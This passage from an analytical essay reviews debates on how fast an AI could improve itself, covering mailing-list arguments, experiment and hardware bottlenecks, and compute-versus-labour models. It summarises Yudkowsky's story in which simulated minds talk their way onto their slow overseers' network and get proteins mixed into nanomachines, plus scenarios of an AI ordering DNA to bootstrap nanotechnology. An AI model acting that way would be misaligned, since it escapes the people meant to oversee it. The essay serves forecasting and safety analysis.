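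Critics of the remark also objected to the comparison with a toddler, because an AI might match a small child on some measures and be far better than any adult on others. Its general level would therefore be a poor guide to whether it could improve its own design. This was a good objection, and it applies equally to the phrase "human-level".

Goertzel later gave more weight to programming. IFLScience quotes him as saying that a system able to design and write code well enough to improve on itself could lead to "a full-on intelligence explosion". He expected the step from human-level to radically superhuman AI to take a few years, which is a soft takeoff. According to Futurism, he said language models would not lead to human-level general intelligence by themselves.

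### What language models learned first

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This turned out to answer Yudkowsky's question about what algorithm could learn patterns of thought from a record of human statements. To predict the next line of a proof, a network has to learn something about how mathematicians construct proofs, although the text seldom explains it. Nobody could say in advance what the network would learn or how it would store it, and Yudkowsky was wrong to predict that nothing would happen in such a case.

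Language also came before programming, as Goertzel expected. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, wrote fluent English, but when OpenAI tested it a year later on 164 short programming problems, it solved none. Codex, a related model that OpenAI trained on a large collection of public code, solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. The improvement came from reading other people's code. Goertzel had said this was one of two sources of skill without which a programmer would learn far more slowly.

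The result is weaker support for his claim that code is harder. GPT-3 was trained on far more ordinary prose than code, so the order in which the abilities appeared may reflect its training data. The gap was also short, since language models could write long programs within a few years. They now write much of the code at some AI companies, and they can easily handle sentences as tangled as the one about the dog. If programming required much more advanced thinking than conversation, we would expect a longer delay between the two.

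A language model reads a program as text, just as it reads a novel, and has no built-in view of the numbers that make up its own network. It therefore does not fit Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that lives next to its source code. Its knowledge of networks like itself comes largely from papers and code by human researchers. If it proposes a change to its own training program, it is using knowledge acquired in the way Goertzel described.

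Neither man expected the teaching to go as fast as it did. Goertzel imagined shared work, which can go no faster than the people involved. A person who talks to an AI for 2,000 hours a year at 150 words a minute gets through 18 million words. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion words and pieces of words, or very roughly ten trillion whole words. Speaking that many words would take one person more than half a million years. The AI still had to learn from people, but it could learn from what they had already written. The objection is therefore right that an AI's early ability comes from people, but that gives much less reason to expect a slow takeoff.

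### Practice without human examples

Yudkowsky's claim that code is easy to experiment on fits the second stage of training better. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. This training rewarded correct answers and included no human examples of how to reason towards them. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. It found its own ways to solve the problems, as Yudkowsky had said an AI could do with code. Its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added readable examples when it trained the finished model, R1.

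Absolute Zero Reasoner, a system that researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere presented in May 2025, came closer to his 1999 claim that an AI needs no other kind of problem. The model invented its own programming puzzles, in which it had to predict a program's output, find an input that gave a certain output, or write a program that fitted several examples. A computer ran the code to check each answer. Average scores on separate programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

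Both systems began as networks that had already learned from human text, so neither shows that an AI could start with code alone. Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how far such practice can take a model beyond that text. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua compared models before and after practice. The practised models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. They concluded that practice mostly made a model more reliable at using methods it already had. Researchers at Nvidia trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

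If Yue's group is right in general, human knowledge limits how far an AI can get by this kind of practice, and Goertzel's objection still applies long after the first stage of training. The Nvidia result suggests that the limit comes partly from stopping the training too early. Both experiments used problems whose answers a computer could check with little computation. A computer can also test whether a new training method produces a more intelligent network, but it may have to train the network first.

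Goertzel's visible period has arrived in some form. Since late 2022, people have used AI systems that converse well and know a great deal, and no system has rewritten itself from a poor conversationalist into a superintelligence without people noticing. This fits Goertzel's order of events better than Yudkowsky's. It is harder to say how long AI will take to pass through human level, because these systems surpassed people at some tasks years earlier than at others and so did not reach that level on a single date.

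## The objection that experiments are slow

Engineers need months to make and test a new chip, and doctors may need years to find out whether a drug prolongs life. If most research depends on slow tests like these, an AI that thinks much faster than people will spend most of its time waiting for results. Hanson made an early version of this argument on the Extropians list in September 1996, two years before his long exchange with Yudkowsky.

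### The cost of trying ideas

Hanson was answering Dan Clemmensen, who expected that a superintelligence that included a computer would design better hardware and software for itself, and that each improvement would speed up the next. Clemmensen thought good changes were easy to find, because computing capacity had doubled every 18 months for 30 years. He saw a company that uses its current computers to design its next ones as a primitive version of this self-improvement.

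Hanson agreed that the doubling would probably continue, but he doubted that its pace depended much on the researchers' intelligence. Good ideas were plentiful, he wrote, and the big expense was "the grunge work of trying them out". He thought intelligence helped only a little in predicting which ideas would work, and that the size of the world market for computers determined how much testing got done. He therefore expected AI to raise the growth rate without "a flash of super-accelerating growth".

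His evidence was how companies hire. He argued that if progress were very sensitive to the number of researchers, companies would employ far more of them, and if it were sensitive to their intelligence, companies would pay more for clever people. The point about numbers looks weaker now, because chip companies did hire far more researchers and needed them just to keep Moore's Law going. As for intelligence, salaries may show that an engineer with an IQ of 150 is worth little more than one with an IQ of 130, but this is weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

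An AI could do much of the routine work of an experiment itself, such as building the prototype, running the test and recording what happened. It could do less to shorten the waiting. A wafer of chips spends weeks in the factory and a mouse takes two or three years to grow old, however well the experiment is planned.

### Two kinds of delay

Slow experiments could delay the AI's own improvement or its effect on the rest of the world. List members often argued about both at once, but one delay can happen without the other. An AI might go through a hard takeoff, rewriting its software to become vastly superhuman within a week, and still need years of clinical trials to cure Alzheimer's disease.

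In June 1999 Doug Jones objected to Yudkowsky that an AI which rewrites its software also needs faster hardware, and that the time it takes to design and make that hardware would slow any runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that somebody had already connected a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to the internet. He added that an AI could email a DNA sequence to a supplier and send the DNA on to a laboratory that makes proteins. The whole process would take about a week.

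A week is reasonable for one trial, but Jones's objection depends on how many trials the AI needs. If it has to examine each protein before it can design the next, fifty rounds take nearly a year. Yudkowsky's 1998 estimate of an hour to a year relied on molecular manufacturing, so slow trials would count against it even if the AI could improve its software without running experiments.

It is hard to find posts from 2000 to 2005 in either archive in which someone argues that nanotechnology, chip-making or biology must wait for physical trials. The closest are nearly all from the Extropians list, and most are about some other obstacle. The hundreds of thousands of surviving messages may include more, but the objection seems to have been much less prominent than those about complexity or learning from people.

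Fabulich (July 2000) predicted in *No nanotech before AI* that nanotechnology would develop slowly without AI. He wrote that builders already have machines that can lift and place steel, but nobody can leave metal and concrete beside some robots and tell them to build a skyscraper from the blueprints. Engineers with a machine that could place individual atoms would have the same problem. He expected slow progress because automation is difficult, and he thought an AI could overcome this difficulty.

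Yudkowsky replied the next day that engineers might at first have to assemble anything more complicated than raw diamond by hand, watching for errors. He guessed that the materials would start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram and get ten times cheaper every year or so. At that rate, a material would take about nine years to fall from a million dollars a gram to a dollar a kilogram. He was describing nanotechnology that arrives before AI, so he could accept this slow start and still expect a superintelligence to move much faster.

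Later that week, Billy Brown came closer to making the objection. He expected that researchers extending current techniques would need several decades to learn enough about neurons to simulate a brain without modelling every detail. In January 2002 Leitl reminded Atkins, who thought software was the main bottleneck, that much of the technology of the Singularity consisted of machines that make things. Such machines need control systems that can process complex sensor signals within about 20 milliseconds. In March 2004 a member of extropy-chat, the successor to the Extropians list, wondered whether engineers would have to design a separate assembler for every type of part.

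In May 2002, Robert Bradbury, another Extropians member, wrote of a thousand years or so of gradual adaptation to the Singularity, which he thought made a hard takeoff questionable, "at least in the physical realm". Leitl agreed that physical growth could only go so fast. He thought some technologies might even need the entire energy output of a star, and that it would take time to get past each such bottleneck. But because exponential growth adds up quickly, he thought machines that started with small, easily accessible rocks would need only a few years to dim the Sun.

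Even Leitl's fast case took years. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had written that he expected the world's last hunter-gatherers to "join the transhuman club the same day I do". However, he was describing a superintelligence that already had nanotechnology, so his prediction doesn't include the time any slow trials would take before that point.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a project takes ten years, half spent on thinking and half on experiments, and the two never overlap. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the experiments still take five years, so the project is only twice as fast. If better planning also removes 90% of the experiments, six months of them remain and the project is 20 times as fast.

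| Speed of thinking | Experiments still needed | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times human | All | 5.5 years | 1.8 times |
| Instantaneous | All | 5 years | 2 times |
| Human | 10% | 5.5 years | 1.8 times |
| Instantaneous | 10% | 6 months | 20 times |
| Instantaneous | 1% | 18 days | 200 times |

Faster thinking and better planning each achieve little alone. In the table, speed shortens the thinking and intelligence reduces the number of experiments. Mike Linksvayer had drawn the same distinction on the Extropians list in April 2002. He wrote that a rat's mind running on a computer at many times its natural speed would presumably do no more intelligent work than a rat, while an AI with an IQ of 300 that ran a thousand times slower than a person might do little work, but extremely interesting work. Yudkowsky's argument in 1999 and earlier had relied heavily on speed,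 which alone can do no better than the table's second row.

Even in the last row, the project takes far longer than an hour. To finish in an hour, the AI would have to eliminate all but about one part in 44,000 of the experimental time. But the speed-up depends heavily on how much of a field's time goes to experiments. If they take only 1% of the total, instantaneous thinking alone makes the work 100 times as fast. If they take 90%, it saves only a tenth of the time, and also removing nine in ten experiments makes the work 11 times as fast.

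### Getting more from each observation

Yudkowsky's fullest argument that a better reasoner needs far fewer experiments is a story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars start to flicker bright and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. About four million bits arrive over a month and a half, and another batch follows ten years later. Physicists and cryptographers gradually work out that the batches are successive pictures of objects in another universe with five dimensions, and they infer much of its physics.

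The senders are unintelligent beings who run our universe as a simulation, and they think extremely slowly. The people on Earth learn the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet, and solve that universe's equivalent of the protein folding problem. They then persuade somebody to mix vials of proteins that arrive in the post, and the proteins assemble themselves into nanomachines. All this takes half a billion years on Earth and three days for the senders. Yudkowsky intends the senders to represent us and Earth to represent a superintelligence.

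The story rests on the argument that one extra bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty ideal yes-or-no observations are therefore enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a few seconds of video contain many millions of bits. Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near the limit of what can be inferred from data. He claimed that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

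He is right that the limit is far above human performance. But a reasoner can reach it only with data relevant to the question and infinite computing power to compare every possible hypothesis. A real AI has to find the right hypothesis and calculate what it predicts with limited computing power. The people in the story also read some of the senders' physics papers and learn from experiments the senders had already done.

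In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist argued that the claim about the apple was wrong, or at least misleading. By a rough calculation, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling a metre differ by about a nanometre, while a single webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. The film could suggest relativity to a very good mathematician but could not show that it was true. Yudkowsky allowed for this, saying only that relativity would be under consideration and perhaps not the leading hypothesis. People decided between the theories by measuring Mercury's orbit and starlight passing the Sun. An AI that wants to build something needs to know which hypothesis is correct, so it would have needed those measurements or similar ones.

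A more practical version of the argument appears on the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, thinking can substitute for testing in several ways. An AI can find the answer in existing observations, devise a faster test, run many quick but unreliable tests at once, or combine several complicated tests.

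chaotropy's blog post *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* gives a small example of using old observations, though it otherwise takes the opposite side. Researchers at IBM filmed a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, at what they said was 400 frames per second. Others later argued that the true rate was 500, because at 400 the pendulum would gain energy at some points, which is impossible when nothing is driving it. They could identify the likely mistake using conservation of energy, without filming the pendulum again.

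Faster tests also exist in medicine. Doctors can judge an HIV drug within weeks by measuring the virus in a patient's blood, instead of waiting years to see who dies. But researchers first needed slower studies to show that this measure was a good guide to survival. Other quick measures have proved unreliable. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths, until a large trial found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

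Running trials in parallel saves time but requires more money and equipment. If a project needs ten month-long experiments, and each yes-or-no result determines which experiment comes next, running them one after another takes ten months. An AI could finish in a month by simultaneously running every experiment that might be needed, but it would have to run 1,023 experiments instead of ten. It couldn't do this if a later experiment used something an earlier one produced, such as a new strain of bacteria.

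In the 2000s, researchers in Aberystwyth and Cambridge built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them. It could start more than a thousand cultures a day, but each took up to five days to grow. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, argued over what Adam and a similar machine at Cornell implied about a superintelligence. The Cornell machine had worked out laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums, but critics pointed out that its designers had programmed it to look for quantities that stay constant. One participant replied that if narrow programs could already do simple science far faster than people, a superintelligence was more likely to manage the hard parts. This is reasonable, but much of the difficulty in science is deciding what to look for and what to measure, and the designers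 had made those decisions for the Cornell machine.

### Known laws and poor measurements

Simulation can replace an experiment when researchers know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to calculate what follows from them. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short answer to a common question about AI, makes the same exception for physics that is unknown or requires too much computation. Airflow over a wing is well suited to simulation. According to widely quoted figures, Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner and only 11 for the 787, about 25 years later. That is an 86% cut, close to the 90% in the arithmetic above. Yet the 787 took more than seven years from launch to first commercial service, while the 767 took about four. Supplier and assembly problems caused much of the delay, and better airflow calculations could not have prevented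 them.

The people in Yudkowsky's story solve protein folding through thought. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold program could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that prediction would replace many trials. But DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had already measured through half a century of experiments.

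Chaotic systems set a stricter limit, because a tiny error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every second, a measurement accurate to a millimetre is wrong by a metre after three seconds, and measuring a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only six seconds. The double pendulum is chaotic even though physicists know its laws perfectly, and chaotropy used the IBM film to study how far ahead anyone could predict its motion. A superintelligence would face the same limit when forecasting the weather, though it could sometimes avoid the problem by building things that don't depend on chaotic details, as engineers do when they design bridges without forecasting each gust of wind.

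In biology and medicine, often nobody has taken the necessary measurements. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that AI's own improvement faces the same problem, because AI companies have already used the easy data, and better AI will need knowledge people have never written down and properties of objects that nobody can extract from video. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast rapid progress, proposed collecting such data with robots. The article replies that forecasters like him overestimate how fast anyone can change the world. The objection is strong for an AI that has to repair machinery or treat patients, but weaker for one whose only immediate task is to write better AI software, because most of the evidence it needs comes from running programs.

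### Checking results in mathematics and biology

Mathematics doesn't require a laboratory. If a mathematician or an AI writes a proof in Lean, a programming language made for writing proofs, a computer can check every step without a human referee.

People have to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. If an AI wrote 700 such papers, one mathematician checking a paper a week would need more than 13 years to get through them. Testing ideas can thus become the slow part even of mathematics when an AI produces them faster than anyone can verify them. But this delay is much easier to remove than a delay in a laboratory, because an AI that learns to translate its arguments into Lean can have a computer check them.

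Lean can verify a mathematical proof by checking the reasoning, but no program can confirm a claim about a living cell that way. An AI may notice a pattern in old measurements that the people who took them missed, but somebody still has to test the claim on real cells, which grow at the same rate whether an AI or a person is doing the research.

AI research falls between these fields. Testing a new training method requires no living cells, but it can require a long run on a lot of hardware.

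### From better AI to new technology

Researchers have studied how AI could improve itself much more than how long it would then take to develop new technologies. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), Epoch AI judged it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all AI research. It was much less sure that a large population of such AIs could then develop technologies like molecular manufacturing in a couple of years. Hardly anyone had tried to work out how hard particular technologies are to build.

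Epoch AI proposed that a researcher first define one technology exactly, then state what the AIs can do, how many there are and what equipment they control, and finally estimate how long they would need to develop it. The researcher can assume, for instance, a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could build molecular machines within a few years, smarter ones could too, so the estimate is useful even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of.

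The group found only one public example of such work, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and calculated that it could double in size in weeks. Epoch AI cited Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as evidence that careful forecasts of technology can succeed. He argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI admitted that it had picked successful cases. Tsiolkovsky's case also supports the sceptics, because the first rocket did not reach space until 41 years after he did the essential calculation. Much of that delay came from a lack of money and interest, which a wealthy company with capable AIs might not face, but engineers also had to build and test many engines.

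Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, estimates how fast physical production could grow. Forethought expects this growth to begin after AI starts improving rapidly, and to be slower than AI's improvement at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots. Some kinds of research might not speed up until physical production does, because they need more equipment for experiments.

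In the first stage, AI would direct human workers, for example by watching and listening through their phones and giving advice, and might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the work, including making more robots. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, although one passage in its appendix gives a few years. It based the shorter figure partly on American factories, which hold about twice as much capital as the value they add each year. That ratio suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought expects good management by AI to shorten.

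The number of robots would double faster as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought thinks their growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in their number. If it takes three, and the first doubling in number takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 5.4 years. If the first doubling takes three years, the increase takes about 16. Either would transform the world economy, but at the speed of a soft takeoff, even if the AI in charge had gone through a hard takeoff.

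Later growth could be much faster. Fruit flies, which have brains and build copies of themselves, can double in number within days, so Forethought considers a doubling time of days or weeks a plausible limit for very advanced machines. It also says AI might develop nanotechnology early and skip much of the slow growth, as Yudkowsky expected in 1999. How soon that could happen depends on how many trials nanotechnology needs, and Epoch AI found that almost nobody had made estimates of this kind.

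## The objection that hardware sets the pace

An AI that only rewrites its own software doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or for factories to build robots, but it still needs a computer. Around 2000, even the largest computers were probably much less powerful than a human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought AI could advance only about as fast as computers did. Leitl argued that a program might need far more computing power to become intelligent than to run afterward.

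### Estimates from the brain

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, based his estimate of the brain's power on the retina, the layer of the eye that detects edges and movement. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also by Moravec, gives the calculation. The retina makes about a million detections ten times a second, and a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated the brain's power at 100 million MIPS.

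Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* puts the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion operations per second. Matching one brain would have taken about 67 of these machines, if an operation is roughly an instruction, or a million of the 100-MIPS workstations that Moravec treated as standard equipment for an AI researcher.

In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of brain cells and arrived at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Dan Clemmensen, by contrast, thought affordable hardware was already nearly sufficient. Moravec had rated Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for playing chess. Clemmensen guessed that an engineer could get similar power for other tasks by adding 256 reprogrammable chips to a good desktop computer, for less than $6,000.

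Even a hundredfold disagreement about the brain's computing power changes the predicted date by less than seven years if the price of computing power halves every year, as Moravec assumed.

In February 1999 Jeff Davis asked the Extropians list whether anyone could assemble enough hardware for a self-enhancing AI, leaving aside software, money and electricity. Billy Brown based his answer on the CAM-Brain Machine, a special-purpose computer whose 72 chips simulated about 37 million simplified neurons at roughly human speed. He estimated that a system with a trillion simplified neurons would cost several billion dollars and need a network that engineers would take a couple of years to build. At that scale, it would have taken about 27,000 machines and nearly two million chips. Brown considered the system roughly equivalent to a human brain, which has a tenth as many neurons but probably does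 much more with each. Davis had also asked about a superintelligence with a thousand times as many connections as a brain, each working a thousand times as fast, and Brown thought this was well out of reach.

Mike and Donna Deering were far more optimistic in a June 2002 message to SL4. They claimed that a $1,000 desktop computer was at most three doublings short of human-level problem solving, because much of the brain runs the body, provides spare capacity or sits idle. Leitl answered that estimates of the brain's power tended to rise as people learned more about it. He also doubted that anyone could lose every second neuron without noticing. Yudkowsky thought at the time that a brain might have millions or even hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a personal computer. At 18 months per doubling, closing that gap would take 30 to 40 years, compared with four and a half years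 for the Deerings' three doublings.

### Building a mind and running one

In February 2002 Leitl told Goertzel that a "bootstrap requires *more* resources, not less of it". This is his best-known remark on the subject, but he was objecting only to the slowness of Novamente's internal language.

In his answer to the Deerings, he made the general point that even if a finished AI could run on a modest computer, it might take "a lot of crunch" to get to that stage. Similarly, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years and a vast number of animals to produce it.

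Language models have proved him right about this. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3. A computer that matched Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 100 years to do that. With enough memory, the same computer could in principle run the trained network and write nearly 300 words or pieces of words per second.

In April 2002 Mike Linksvayer questioned whether complaining about slow hardware was any use. Computers were already a thousand times faster than in the mid-1980s, and he asked what anyone could do towards AI with another factor of a thousand that they couldn't do already. Leitl replied that the speed at which computers move data in and out of memory had risen much less. He also thought the first use for a lot of big machines was to find out how to use them. Clever methods depend on a limited supply of clever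 people, he argued, but with more computing power researchers could use cruder methods that try a great many possibilities.

Linksvayer (2002) answered that any given amount of hardware would arrive fairly soon and on a predictable schedule, while it was unclear how to get adequate software. He was right about the schedule, but progress in software depended on hardware more than he thought. As Leitl had expected, more hardware helped people discover which software was worth having. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained a neural network on two graphics cards and won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their basic training method had been known since the 1980s, but computers then were too slow and collections of images too small for it to work nearly as well.

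### Better software, waiting and buying

In his 1998 answer to More, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI almost certainly needed some minimum of computing power to take off, and that the amount of power might influence its course as much as its whole architecture did. He thought a superintelligence might be able to write a seed AI for a Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986, but that people or an early AI probably could not.

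His first reply to the objection was that better software gets more out of the same machine. He still held this view in 2008, when he suspected that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. A comment under *Hard Takeoff* quotes the passage.

The 700-fold cut in the training needed to match GPT-2 is good evidence that such savings exist. But the people who found the better algorithms had more computing power to experiment with every year, so we can't tell from it how much they would have found on 2019 computers.

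If software gains ran out, the AI could wait for faster hardware. Yudkowsky thought an AI with too little computing power might stay at the human level until that power had doubled two or three more times, or three to four and a half years at 18 months per doubling. He conceded that hardware could turn a hard takeoff into a soft one for a while, though he expected the AI to get past the human level eventually.

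The AI's owners could also buy more computers. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 chapter on the speed of a takeoff, includes the argument that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware. Over time, high demand would raise prices and encourage manufacturers to produce more. This reply is strong when a small team has built the AI on a few machines. It is weaker when a company already has a large share of the world's AI chips, because a company with a tenth of them could increase its supply at most tenfold by buying all the others.

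Even a very large amount of hardware might not be enough by itself to create a superintelligence. In an April 2002 discussion of the idle capacity of home computers, Atkins doubted that access to that capacity would be enough to create one at all, let alone suddenly. Leitl replied that he didn't know.

### Chip engineers on their own chips

Faster computers might also speed up the design of the next computers. In November 1999 Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and thought more computers and people would be harder to coordinate. Brown did not expect diminishing returns any time soon. He compared making faster computers to making factories more efficient, which engineers can do in many ways, rather than to making faster aeroplanes, where physical limits are harder to avoid. He also thought automation was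 making coordination easier.

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* distinguishes two situations. In the ordinary one, Intel's engineers use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they had to use computers from 1998, or if somebody gave them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time in Moore's Law would barely change, perhaps from 18 months to 17 or 19, because computer speed was not what limited the engineers' work. Intel probably spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories.

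In the other situation, the engineers are simulated minds running on the chips they design. As in Solomonoff's example, each doubling of speed then takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 18 months, infinitely many fit into three years. If *y* is the time the engineers experience and their speed grows as e^*y*, then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*.

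Yudkowsky assumed that robots, sensors and factories would speed up too, and he called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He used it to show how full feedback would change the growth curve. He imagined giving the engineers chips from six doublings ahead, which would hardly help ordinary engineers but would make simulated ones work 64 times as fast. If technical problems then stopped progress for ten years of the simulated engineers' time, the rest of the world would wait only about two months.

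A commenter called GenericThinker objected that engineers have to simulate each new chip before they make it, which would be impossible on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers at a small cost for the company. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Hanson thought the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

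The point about simulation matters more for the simulated engineers than for Intel. Suppose 17 months of each 18-month cycle are engineers' work and one month is computer time, and each new chip is twice as hard to simulate as the last. The computers also get twice as fast, which halves the engineers' time but keeps the simulation at one month. The cycles then last 18 months, 9.5 months, 5.3 months, 3.1 months and so on, never falling below one month. The speed no longer becomes infinite, but the chips eventually improve about 4,000-fold a year. A real factory would slow this down much more.

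### Experiments that use up the chips

Yudkowsky's view of Intel was plausible in 2008, but the leading AI companies spend their money differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research. It estimates that only a minority of the research spending went to the final training of the models OpenAI released, and most of the rest went to experiments and other development work.

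The modern form of the objection starts from the experiments that AI research requires. To test a new training method, researchers train models with and without it and compare the results. If a company has 100,000 chips for research and each test needs 1,000 of them for a week, it can run 5,200 full-length tests a year. A million AI researchers with excellent ideas would have the same limit. They could choose better tests and learn more from each result, but to run more tests they would have to use fewer chips for each one or finish some sooner, for example by stopping failures early.

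AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute for experiments, compute for running AI workers and compute for training the finished model, and note that a shortage of any of these could hold back progress. If the total is fixed, using more chips to run AI researchers leaves fewer for experiments.

Many models of a takeoff leave out part of this objection. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines two ways better AI could add to research, by getting more research out of each chip and by taking over tasks that only people could do before. But the model deliberately excludes shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can show when AI could replace human researchers but not whether experiments would then slow the AI down.

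### A formula for researchers and machines

In March 1998, Hanson had asked for a way to settle this question. He wrote to Moravec asking why, if computing power sets the pace of AI, one shouldn't fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

Moravec responded with a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If their employer kept only ten of them and gave each a $10 million supercomputer, they would have it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

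Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Economists already had a suitable one. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*Y* is research output, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, each equal to 1 at the start. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute, as a second driver is useless without a second car. Above 1, either input can replace the other indefinitely.

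Suppose AI supplies more and more labour while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 2/(1 + 1/*L*). Ten times the labour gives 2/1.1, or about 1.8 times the output. Output can't exceed 2, however large *L* becomes. If σ is 0.83, then ρ is −0.2 and the maximum is 2⁵, or 32.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
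|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | About 330 | No limit |

A company at the second row's limit would do a year's research in six months, and one at the third row's limit would do it in 11 days. Elasticities of 0.5 and 0.83 imply very different takeoffs, but an economist would struggle to tell them apart in a small data set.

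Even if the returns parameter *r* is above 1, total research input stops growing once any limit on compute caps the value of extra labour, and progress then slows as it would for a fixed team of human researchers.

### What the estimates depend on

When the first detailed forecasts were made, there was no direct measurement of this elasticity for AI research. In 2023 Davidson published a model of takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model centred on compute, especially the amount needed to train an AI that could do all the thinking work people do. His median estimate for the time between AI being able to automate 20% of this work and being able to automate all of it was 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

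Davidson gave a roughly 65% chance that software progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, and he guessed that the acceleration would last for a hundredfold to a thousandfold improvement. He acknowledged that experiments that need a lot of compute, or repeated training runs lasting several months, could slow progress. That year, an OpenAI employee guessed that research would go about ten times as fast if his colleagues had AIs as good as themselves but 100 times faster. The formula gives the same result at an elasticity of 1, though one person's guess is weak evidence for that value.

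Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on AI companies. They collected figures on research compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed as relative prices changed. If the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages, a company will use about six times as much compute per researcher if the elasticity is 2.6, and won't change the ratio if it is 0.

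In their baseline model, Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute equally and found an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that labour can easily replace compute and a shortage of chips would not stop an acceleration. Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to be about as large as the most advanced models of their time. The elasticity was then close to 0, which means that extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

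The results differ so much because the largest models grew enormously over the period. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow a hundredfold, it can run a hundred times as many small tests of a fixed size, but no more tests at full size. Whitfill and Wu warned that their data were limited, particularly on compute and wages, and planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity better. Their two models are best read as extremes, since researchers usually try ideas on small models and then confirm the promising ones on larger models.

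Davidson also replied to the compute objection for Forethought in 2025, arguing that estimates of elasticity from ordinary industries come from modest changes in the mix of workers and machines, so they are a poor guide to the effect of thousands of times more labour. Companies could also reorganise research around smaller experiments. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can train more models of any given ability. He thought compute was more likely to slow the later stages of a software explosion than the early ones.

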